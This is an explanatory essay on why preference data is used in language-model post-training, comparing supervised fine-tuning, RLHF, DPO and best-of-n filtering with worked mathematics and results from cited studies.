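# Why preference data is used to select a language model's behaviour after pretraining

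## What pretraining teaches and why a choice among behaviours is left over

Developers build a large language model, a neural network that produces text, in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict an enormous body of existing text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers train it further to respond to users as the developers want. Post-training often uses preference data, which records judgements, by people or other models, that one answer to a prompt is better than another. The usual argument for using preference data starts from the fact that people with every sort of aim and skill wrote the pretraining text. A model that predicts this text well can therefore produce both good and bad answers, and nothing in the prediction task favours the good ones.

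### Predicting the next token

Pretraining works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token the writer used, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to give that token a higher probability next time. Over trillions of tokens, the predictions become very good. To write new text, a program draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

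A model can predict the next token better than people do and still be worse at useful work. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested people on next-token prediction and found them consistently worse than GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, two fairly small models. At the time, people were still easily better than language models at answering questions and writing code.

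Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text in the voice of any number of characters and has no fixed way of behaving towards a user. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush, then ran on through the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order and some calendar trivia about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model built on Llama 3.1, also named Bush, but then gave his dates in office and stopped. A base model asked for the capital of France may well reply by asking for the capital of Germany, because such questions often appear in lists of similar ones.

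### Careless code and common error

Imitating the training text can do more harm than producing a rambling answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. A coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but it should write code like the good programmers in its training text, who may be rare. Similarly, a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but it should not assert the misconception in half of its answers about the subject. Better prediction solves neither problem. To predict beginners' code well, for example, a model has to anticipate their mistakes.

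OpenAI researchers tested the coding case on Codex, a GPT model they had further trained on code from GitHub. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), they gave the model some clean prompts and some with subtle bugs, such as an off-by-one error or a single mistyped character. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy prompts, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling the model to write correct code helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) offers a statistical explanation: buggy code in the training text tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a model that imitates the text better should produce more bugs after a buggy prompt.

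Codex's tendency to write buggier code after buggy prompts counts as a choice among behaviours only if it could have written better code. The OpenAI team inferred that it could from its lower bug rate after clean prompts. They also considered whether the buggy prompts confused the model because they were unfamiliar, but thought this a minor factor because GitHub holds plenty of code with similar bugs. Later results make that explanation more plausible. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four models on finishing programs whose given part contained a potential bug. On one benchmark, the potential bugs reduced the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. Most failed completions either ignored the bug or failed to work around it, so it seems the models were at least partly unable to do better.

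Misconceptions of the kind that Rafailov and colleagues have in mind are easy to find. Dekker, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Neuromyths in Education*, put to 242 British and Dutch teachers the statement that we only use 10% of our brain. Of the British teachers 48% accepted it and 26% rejected it; of the Dutch, 46% accepted it and 42% rejected it. The rest did not know. Suppose that written answers to the question divide in the same way. A perfect predictor would then give the myth a probability of just under a half, and a program that draws answers at those odds would assert it almost every second time. Always taking the likeliest answer is no cure, since the myth is the commonest single answer and the program would now assert it every time. (What matters is the share of text and not of people, and believers may write more or less about the brain than debunkers do.)

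In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called such outputs "imitative falsehoods", meaning false answers that the training text makes likely. They wrote 817 questions to elicit them. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest models were generally the least truthful. Larger models did better on control questions that had the same syntax but no misconception behind them, which suggests that the false answers came from imitation rather than confusing wording. The low scores should be discounted somewhat, because Lin and colleagues built part of the set by discarding questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, and because some reference answers are wrong or out of date, according to *HalluLens* (2025).

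Many falsehoods arise for another reason. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a well-fitted base model would make errors even if its training text contained none. The paper's standard example is a birthday that the text mentions once or never. The model has no reliable date to offer, so the best it can do is admit ignorance. Common misconceptions are different, because the training text usually contains both the mistake and its correction.

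Rafailov and colleagues conclude that selecting the wanted behaviour from everything a model can do is "crucial to building AI systems that are safe, performant, and controllable". They do not define these terms, but on a plain reading, a safe system does not provide harmful content that it has the knowledge to produce, such as instructions for making a poison. A performant system works at the top of its ability rather than at the average level of its sources. Developers can decide in advance how a controllable system will act, and can change it, so its behaviour does not depend on the accidental wording of a prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, instead say that a model should be helpful to its user, honest, and harmless to people and the environment. Their list has no counterpart to controllability, which these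 three qualities do not guarantee because a model might have them by luck.

### One prompt through post-training

One of the TruthfulQA questions is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" GPT-3's answer was that you may develop arthritis, which Lin and colleagues count as false. Developers can change that answer in several ways.

Developers can ask a person to write a good answer to a prompt. If the prompt asks about cracking your knuckles, for example, the person might write that the habit is not known to cause arthritis. The prompt and the written answer together make a demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the next-token training on a collection of demonstrations, which makes the model more likely to give similar answers. It also teaches the model to respond to a question by answering it.

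Or they can let the model write two replies, one that links the habit to arthritis and one that denies the link, and ask an annotator which is better. The prompt, the two replies and the verdict make up one item of preference data. The preferred reply is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". As Lambert points out, the chosen reply need not be correct. If both replies wrongly blame the habit for arthritis, the annotator can still prefer the more cautious one, and the model can still learn from that verdict. The data are "on-policy" when the replies come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Preference tuning is any training that uses preference data.

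Annotators cannot judge every reply a model might write, so developers often train a reward model to score replies in their place. This is a second network, usually a language model whose last layer has been changed to output a single number. Training raises that number for chosen answers and lowers it for rejected ones, and the network can then score replies that nobody has judged. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the language model writes fresh replies to the knuckle question and thousands of other prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, the reference model, which is normally the model after SFT. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards odd replies that score highly but are unlike those the reward model was trained on.

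Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) to shorten this procedure. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't generate any text during training. With the two knuckle replies, DPO raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one, again measured against the reference model. The task resembles classification because the model has to tell the better reply from the worse.

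Ouyang and colleagues set the pattern for the longer route with InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Their annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the far larger GPT-3. Recipes have since grown. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used about a million demonstrations and about a million preference pairs. It then added a short stage of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics. In many newer recipes, reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes up a much larger share of the training, and preference data is one ingredient among several.

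### Three claims in one argument

The case for preference data joins three claims, and a reader may accept one while doubting the next:

1. Pretraining leaves a model's behaviour open.
2. Some added signal must settle which behaviour the model shows.
3. That signal has to include comparisons, because demonstrations fall short.

The experiments on whether pretraining leaves behaviour open used Codex and GPT-3, which are old models. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout pretraining. In one test, the model sees a few sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3, and then has to complete 68 − 60. It can continue the pattern and answer 4, or subtract and answer 8. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion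 and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. In another test, the snapshots swung between tracking what is true and tracking what merely sounds true. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady throughout. Wen and colleagues designed these toy prompts to draw out the wrong answer, so the size of the swings is weak evidence about everyday use. But the swings do show that training a model to predict text well can leave unsettled which of two habits it will follow.

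Pretraining leaves behaviour open, but some base models are easier to steer towards a given behaviour than others. In the same work, Wen and colleagues gave two snapshots the same general post-training and then tried prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The snapshot that had done well on the toy tests scored 53% for robustness, and the other scored 21%.

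The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability, and that post-training mainly brings out a way of using them. Lambert agrees that much of post-training draws out what a base model already holds, but he rejects the hypothesis. He points out that base models trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning come to write long chains of reasoning and then do better on a wide range of other reasoning tests. Post-training can select among behaviours whether or not it also adds abilities, because selection requires only that a base model can produce both better and worse answers to the same prompt.

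Without an added training signal, a base model's behaviour depends on the prompt and the frequencies in its training text. Ouyang and colleagues point out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Training must therefore add information about the second objective, which can take many forms. To reduce bugs in the model's code, the Codex team suggested removing faulty code from the pretraining text, labelling that text by quality and then prompting for high-quality code, fine-tuning on good code, or using RLHF. Automatic correctness checks are another option. Most of these signals depend on someone's judgement. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their signal fitted the model to the preferences of their labellers and researchers, not to human values in general. An annotator who believes the myth that we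 use only a tenth of our brains will choose the answer that repeats it.

The claim that comparisons are needed is the contested one, and the two examples from Rafailov and colleagues don't support it. Anyone who knows the facts can write the right answer about the brain, and developers can gather well-made programs. SFT on either would push the model in the wanted direction. Rafailov and colleagues use comparisons for a different reason: relative judgements are "often easier to collect" than expert demonstrations, which is a weaker claim than that comparisons are needed. "Needed" may mean that no set of demonstrations could produce the behaviour, that demonstrations produce a worse model, or only that demonstrations take more effort to reach the same result.

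Writers on the subject seldom say whether they mean that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is too expensive or that it cannot teach the desired behaviour. Lambert's central intuition is that people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This difference is called the generation-verification gap. It mainly makes demonstrations more expensive than comparisons, but it also limits their quality wherever annotators cannot write answers as good as the model's best. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), lists three weaknesses of SFT. Good demonstrations are expensive. A fixed set of them does not adapt to new wishes, though neither does a fixed set of comparisons. Finally, qualities such as tone, harmlessness or creativity have no single correct answer to imitate. This third weakness is the most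 serious, but it does not rule out teaching these qualities with SFT, which can use several different good answers to one prompt.

*Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that preference tuning produced more refined and appropriate responses in its Korean–English model than SFT alone, though this is the company's assessment of its own product. The Codex team observed that most people find it very hard to write code without bugs, and so doubted that commissioning demonstrations would work. Their remedy was to filter existing code with formal analysis or other measures of quality, which provides demonstrations without anyone having to write new ones.

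Each meaning of "needed" requires different evidence. A single well-behaved assistant trained only on demonstrations would refute the claim that training one without preference data is impossible. To test whether demonstrations produce a worse model, researchers have to keep the prompts and the starting model fixed and change only the form of the data. Which form is cheaper depends on how long an annotator takes to write a good answer or to choose between two, and on how much a model learns from each.

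## What imitation and comparison each tell a model, in mathematics

Mathematics can partly settle whether preference data is "needed" in the strongest sense, which is that no set of demonstrations could produce the wanted behaviour. The formulas behind each kind of training determine what model it would produce with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a complete answer, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers $x$ with $y$. All logarithms are natural.

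Suppose a model is asked whether people use only a tenth of their brains. It can give only two answers, the truth (they don't) or the myth (they do), and it starts by giving each half of the time. Of the people who will train it, 60% believe the truth and 40% believe the myth.

### Imitation copies the mixture

SFT minimises the average of $-\log \pi$ over the demonstrated answers, which *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) writes as

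$$L_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(y^{*} \mid x)\right],$$

where $y^{*}$ is the demonstrated answer and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the data. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to what the demonstrators wrote. But the probabilities of all answers to a prompt add up to one, so the demonstrations compete.

If the 60/40 group writes the demonstrations, a model that gives a truthful answer with probability $q$ has a loss of $-0.6 \log q - 0.4 \log(1-q)$. The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when $q = 0.6$. A model that gave truthful answers 99% of the time would have a loss of 1.85, because it would give a probability of only 1% to answers that make up 40% of the data. More demonstrations from the same people would only bring the model closer to 60%.

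The same holds for any number of answers. The loss splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = H(p_{\text{data}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

The entropy $H$ measures how varied the demonstrations are, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from those in the data. It is the average of $\log(p_{\text{data}}/\pi)$ over the demonstrations, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So the model that minimises this loss copies the demonstrators' whole distribution, including their errors, which it makes as often as they did. Pretraining minimises the same loss on web text.

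The SFT loss also has no term for an answer absent from the data. If a bad answer resembles the demonstrated ones, its probability can rise with theirs, and some experiments have measured this effect.

### From verdicts to a reward

Now let the same people compare the two answers instead of writing their own. To turn their verdicts into something a model can maximise, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

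$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With equal rewards, raters split evenly. A gap of 1 gives the better answer 73% of the votes, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. If 60% of raters favour the truth, the gap must be $\log(0.6/0.4) = \log 1.5$, or about 0.41. A reward model estimates such gaps by minimising

$$L_{R} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right],$$

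where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.

Comparisons between two answers give information only about the difference in their rewards, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would not change any predicted preference. A developer therefore cannot tell from the rewards whether both answers are bad.

The gap of 0.41 is also ambiguous, because it fits both a group in which six people in ten are certain of the truth and four are certain of the myth, and a group in which everyone is unsure but leans slightly towards the truth. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-tuning methods, cites a result that pairwise verdicts alone are not enough to identify how preferences vary among types of annotator. It adds that human preferences sometimes run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating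 A, and that no set of scores can reproduce such a circle.

### Rewards reweight what the model already does

RLHF looks for the model that earns the most reward without straying too far from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the form that Rafailov and colleagues use, it solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

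The average now runs over answers that the model itself writes, and $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the reference. The solution is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^{*}$ into the objective. After some rearrangement it becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$. The choice of $\pi$ has no effect on the first term, and the second is at its best, zero, only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$.

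In other words, the ideal preference-tuned model takes each answer's reference probability, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescales. For two answers, of which a share $p$ of raters prefers the truth, the odds are

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(\text{truth})}{\pi^{*}(\text{myth})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{truth})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{myth})} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

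*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves an equivalent result for RLHF and DPO. The table shows how often the example model's output would be true after each kind of training.

| Training | 80% of people favour the truth | 60% favour it | 40% favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on their demonstrations | 80% | 60% | 40% |
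| Preference tuning, β = 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Preference tuning, β = 0.1 | 99.9999% | 98% | 2% |
| Preference tuning, β = 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

At β = 1, this model learns exactly the same thing from comparisons as from demonstrations. The selection comes from making β small, which raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, a 60% majority, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, becomes odds of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is usually between 10 and 100.

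The right-hand column shows what happens if only 40% of raters favour the true answer. The same training almost eliminates that answer, because preference tuning selects what most raters prefer, whether or not it is true. The model then does far worse than one that merely imitates the raters.

In this example, the SFT model can reach the same result without comparisons, because people write each answer exactly as often as they prefer it. The model tells the truth 60% of the time, and sharpening it by raising its odds to the tenth power also brings this to 98%. The two kinds of data lead to different results when a good answer is rare in what people write but popular once they see it. Suppose that only 5% of demonstrations contain the truth, perhaps because few people would think of it unprompted, yet 60% of raters prefer it when they see both answers side by side. SFT gives 5% truth, and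 sharpening the SFT model gives practically none. Preference tuning that starts from the SFT model, with β = 0.1, gives 75%. Comparisons measure how good an answer is separately from how common it is, which a developer needs when good programmers are a minority in the training text.

The same amplification removes variety that a developer may want to keep. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60% of preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates work, a sharply tuned model may try constructions every time and fail. They propose splitting the KL penalty in two, so that a developer can set the sharpness separately from the pull towards the reference model. One setting restores the raters' proportions. In their experiments a middle setting worked best, and they suggest that some sharpening helps because part of the disagreement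 between raters is noise. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in their data set.

### DPO, step by step

DPO reaches the same optimum from the verdicts directly. Rafailov and colleagues derive it by running the solution above backwards:

1. Take the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^{*}$ and solve for the reward: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$.
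2. Subtract the reward of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. This matters because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can afford to compute.
3. Put the difference into the Bradley-Terry model. The probability of each verdict now depends only on the two models' probabilities for the two answers.
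4. Replace $\pi^{*}$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and adjust it to make the observed verdicts as likely as possible.

Write $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ for the reward that the model in training implies. The resulting loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

This is the reward model's loss with $\hat r$ in place of $r$, so the language model doubles as its own reward model. Each training step follows the direction

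$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}} \big(\underbrace{\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}_{\text{raise the chosen answer}} - \underbrace{\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}_{\text{lower the rejected one}}\big)\Big].$$

The weight depends on how wrongly the model ranks the pair. At the start, the model equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The weight drops to about 0.05 when the model ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 3, and rises to about 0.95 when it ranks the pair wrongly by the same margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make a model's output degenerate.

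The weights also determine what DPO does when raters disagree. Suppose 100 raters compare the truth with the myth, and 60 choose the truth. Each of those 60 verdicts pushes the model towards the truth with a weight of $1-s$, where $s$ is the model's current estimate of the share of raters who prefer the truth. Each of the other 40 pushes it towards the myth with a weight of $s$. The pushes balance when $60(1-s) = 40s$, which gives $s = 0.6$. The implicit reward gap is then $\log 1.5$. At β = 0.1, the model's odds of giving the truth rather than the myth must move from 1:1 to 58:1 to produce that gap. Training therefore settles at a 98% probability of the truth, as the formula for the optimum predicts.

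The balance requires some raters to prefer each response. If only one rater judges a pair, the data look unanimous, so the weight never reaches zero and widening the gap always lowers the loss. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training, and give this as one reason it overfits more easily than RLHF. Identity preference optimization, a variant of DPO, replaces the loss with a squared error around a fixed target gap, so training stops widening the gap once it reaches the target.

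DPO also does not guarantee that the chosen answer becomes more common. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out that the loss can improve while the chosen answer's probability falls, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Suppose two answers each start at 10%. If the chosen one drops to 5% and the rejected one to 1%, the model now favours the chosen answer, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to answers that nobody judged. SFT on the chosen answer would have raised its probability.

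### Answers the model hardly ever gives

Preference tuning multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. If the reference model almost always gives one of two answers, tuning can leave the other with almost no probability, whatever the raters prefer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this extreme case preference collapse. At β = 1, for example, an answer that starts at 1% and wins 60% of the votes reaches only 1.5%.

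In theory, a smaller β relaxes this limit. At β = 0.1, a 60% majority raises an answer's probability from one in a million to only 58 in a million, but an 80% majority multiplies its odds by about a million, which raises its probability to about one half. In practice, the harder problem is finding such an answer, because raters can't prefer a reply they never see. Each RLHF update uses replies the model has just written, so it cannot reward a good reply that the model never writes.

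Coverage describes how readily a model produces good answers. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a prompt as one divided by the probability of a best answer, which is the average number of attempts a model needs to produce one. Coverage determines how well best-of-n sampling works, in which a program draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the best answer has a probability of 2%, about 150 draws will include it 95% of the time. If its probability is one in a million, reaching the same 95% takes about three million draws. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a related measure of coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed.

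*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training, using a simplified language model whose internal features stay fixed. If the model initially gives the right answer with probability $\alpha$, the number of answers that training must score grows roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha$. If the model is no better than random guessing on a prompt, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. A reward after every token removes this barrier, because the model can then build a good answer piece by piece. Ordinary preference data lacks this advantage because it gives only one verdict for a whole answer.

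*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows the limit directly in an experiment that rewarded models only for producing one particular quotation. Models that almost never produced it at the start, including the unmodified Qwen3-8B Base, did not learn it at all, but training could succeed when the starting probability was high enough.

Results on mathematics problems are less clear-cut. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models did better after reinforcement learning when given a few attempts at a problem, but their base models often caught up when given many, as reweighting predicts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) counted correct answers among 1,024 attempts per question, before and after a Qwen model was trained on mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the number of questions answered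 correctly at least once fell from 27 to 25 out of 30. On the 2025 contest it rose from 23 to 25, and the trained model solved one geometry question 24 times that the base model had never solved. But zero successes in 1,024 attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.29%, so training may have raised a small probability to about 2% rather than created a new ability. These studies used rewards for correct answers instead of human preferences, but the formula for the optimum applies to any reward.

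Good coverage at the start does not guarantee success either. The closed-form solution describes the model that training should produce, but Huang and colleagues show that training can fail to reach it. They construct a case in which the base model finds a best answer within about six attempts on average. Basic reinforcement learning steadily increases the average reward by favouring decent answers, while the probability of a best answer collapses. Recovery can take exponentially many steps. A KL penalty does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit large improvements also permits the collapse. They propose training in stages, resetting the reference model to the latest version and applying a strong penalty at each stage. If each stage reached its exact optimum, ten stages at β = 1 would produce the same model as one stage at β = 0.1.

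Demonstrations can improve coverage in a way that comparisons cannot easily match. An expert can write an answer that the model would never have produced, and SFT will raise its probability directly. *TailSFT* (2026) treats this as a main purpose of SFT before reinforcement learning, because later training can find useful answers only if the model already gives them enough probability. The demonstrations must contain such answers. Chen and colleagues assume the same of pretraining text, and show that a model trained by next-token prediction learns to cover the answers in its data faster than it learns their exact frequencies.

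DPO on a fixed data set also cannot search for better answers. According to Raheja and Pochhi, its guarantees therefore require data that cover everything the model might come to write, whereas reinforcement learning on answers the model generates during training needs data that cover only what the best model would write.

Rare bad answers cause the opposite difficulty. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) observe that reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model samples it. They had a small model continue "This man is a" with up to two tokens and penalised toxic continuations. Standard methods quickly cut the probability of swear words but then made little further progress, because the model rarely wrote them any more. When Zhao and colleagues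 added a second model that searches for bad outputs, the probability fell much further while barely reducing average reward. A failure that occurs once in a million answers still matters for a system that answers billions of queries, because it would occur thousands of times.

### Filtering is a judgement too

Developers usually hire good writers and throw out bad answers before training on demonstrations. In the running example, an editor who knows the facts could delete the 40% of demonstrations that repeat the myth, and SFT on the rest would produce a model that always tells the truth. If so, imitation can select behaviour without preference data.

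The mathematics supports this. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the objective of reinforcement learning. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the proof. Let $R(y)$ be 1 for answers that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, and suppose the unfiltered answers come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The chance that the trained model gives a passing answer is

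$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\, R(y)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[R(y)\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

because $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for every positive $u$. The only part of the right-hand side that training can change is the average of $R(y) \log \pi(y \mid x)$, which is the SFT objective on the answers that passed. Lowering the SFT loss therefore raises a floor under the success rate. The two sides are equal for passing answers whose probability has not changed, and the floor becomes less informative as the model moves away from the source of its data. Qin and Springenberg reweight the examples to keep the bound tighter.

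But the filter $R$ is a reward, and someone has to supply it. Whoever keeps one answer to a prompt and discards another is judging the first to be better. Le Roux and colleagues describe SFT on rewarded answers as imitation of a new distribution, the original one multiplied by the reward. Ordinary SFT is then the special case in which every answer has a reward of +1. On this view, even training on unfiltered demonstrations treats them all as equally good.

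Best-of-n sampling followed by SFT makes the hidden judgement visible. A program draws $n$ answers from the reference model, a reward model picks the best, and developers use the winners as demonstrations. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give the distribution of the winners as

$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = n\, Q(y)^{n-1}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

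where $Q(y)$ is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than $y$. This is another reweighting of the reference model. With $n = 8$, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes nearly four times as likely and a median answer sixteen times less likely. The winner beats a fresh answer from the reference model $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 89% for $n = 8$. Gui and colleagues prove that almost no other method achieves a higher win rate for the same KL divergence from the reference. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows, under simplifying assumptions, that the best-of-n distribution approaches the solution of the KL-penalised objective. An SFT run that copies the winners therefore ends up close to where RLHF would have taken the model, and it does so by using the same preferences.

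Filtering turns a majority among raters into near-certainty in the model only if the raters' judgements are pooled first. Suppose the model that starts at 50/50 gives ten answers for each training example, and a reward model fitted to all the raters picks the winner. The reward model always scores the truth 0.41 higher than the myth, so the truth wins unless all ten answers repeat the myth. SFT on these winners trains the model to give the truth 99.9% of the time. If a different rater picks each winner, the 40% who believe the myth will nearly always pick it, and SFT again trains the model to give the truth 60% of the time.

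Filtered SFT also discards information, because it drops rejected answers from the data and the loss then treats them like answers that nobody ever considered. Le Roux and colleagues point out that this is wasteful on hard problems, where good answers are scarce and most of what the model writes is an example of what to avoid. But a loss that only lowers the log-probability of bad answers has no lower bound, and minimizing it eventually wrecks the model. DPO avoids the most direct form of this problem because its updates shrink as the model's ranking of the answers improves. Gui and colleagues also make use of bad answers, by training their imitation of best-of-n on both the best and the worst of the $n$ answers.

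This mathematics implies that comparisons are not strictly necessary, because SFT can copy any distribution of answers, including a preference-tuned model's. A developer can collect enough of that model's answers and use them as demonstrations. These demonstrations indirectly reflect the raters' preferences, but nobody who trains on them has to compare anything. If every filter counted as preference data, including a program that tests code or a manager who hires skilled writers, then preference data would be necessary by definition, and no experiment on demonstrations could show otherwise.

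## Why judging answers may teach more than writing them

Even where demonstrations would be enough, judging answers may have three advantages over writing them. People often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. People who write demonstrations do not know which facts the model has learned, so their answers may train it to guess. And a neural network may need less data to learn to judge answers than to write them.

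### What a verdict costs and how far to trust it

A reader can often tell which of two summaries is clearer without being able to write either. Liu, Shi and Sun give this as a reason to collect comparisons once supervised fine-tuning has taught a model the basics.

A verdict carries much less information than a demonstration, however. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit and does not show which sentence decided it, whereas a written answer specifies every word. If a good answer takes twenty minutes to write and a verdict takes two, judging is the better use of an annotator's time only if ten verdicts improve the model more than one demonstration does. Experiments with fixed budgets can measure this. Ranking several answers at once makes judging more efficient, because an annotator who ranks four answers to a prompt has compared six pairs.

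Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, called human feedback very expensive and slow, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model writes during training. A reward model removes most of the need for human scoring. Goldberg suggested another solution, in which people write reference answers once and a second model checks whether the trained model's answers mean the same thing. The trained model is then judged against the demonstrations rather than taught to imitate their text.

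Verdicts are also noisy, and raters disagreed 37% of the time in the data set that Slocum and colleagues used. If one answer in each pair is better, and every rater independently spots it with the same probability, then 63% agreement implies that each rater is right about three times in four. A majority vote among three raters would then be right about 85% of the time. Developers cannot average three written answers in this way and can only pick the best one, which itself requires judging them.

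Voting does not correct a mistake that raters share, such as the belief that we use only a tenth of our brains. Some disagreements are matters of taste, where neither rater is wrong.

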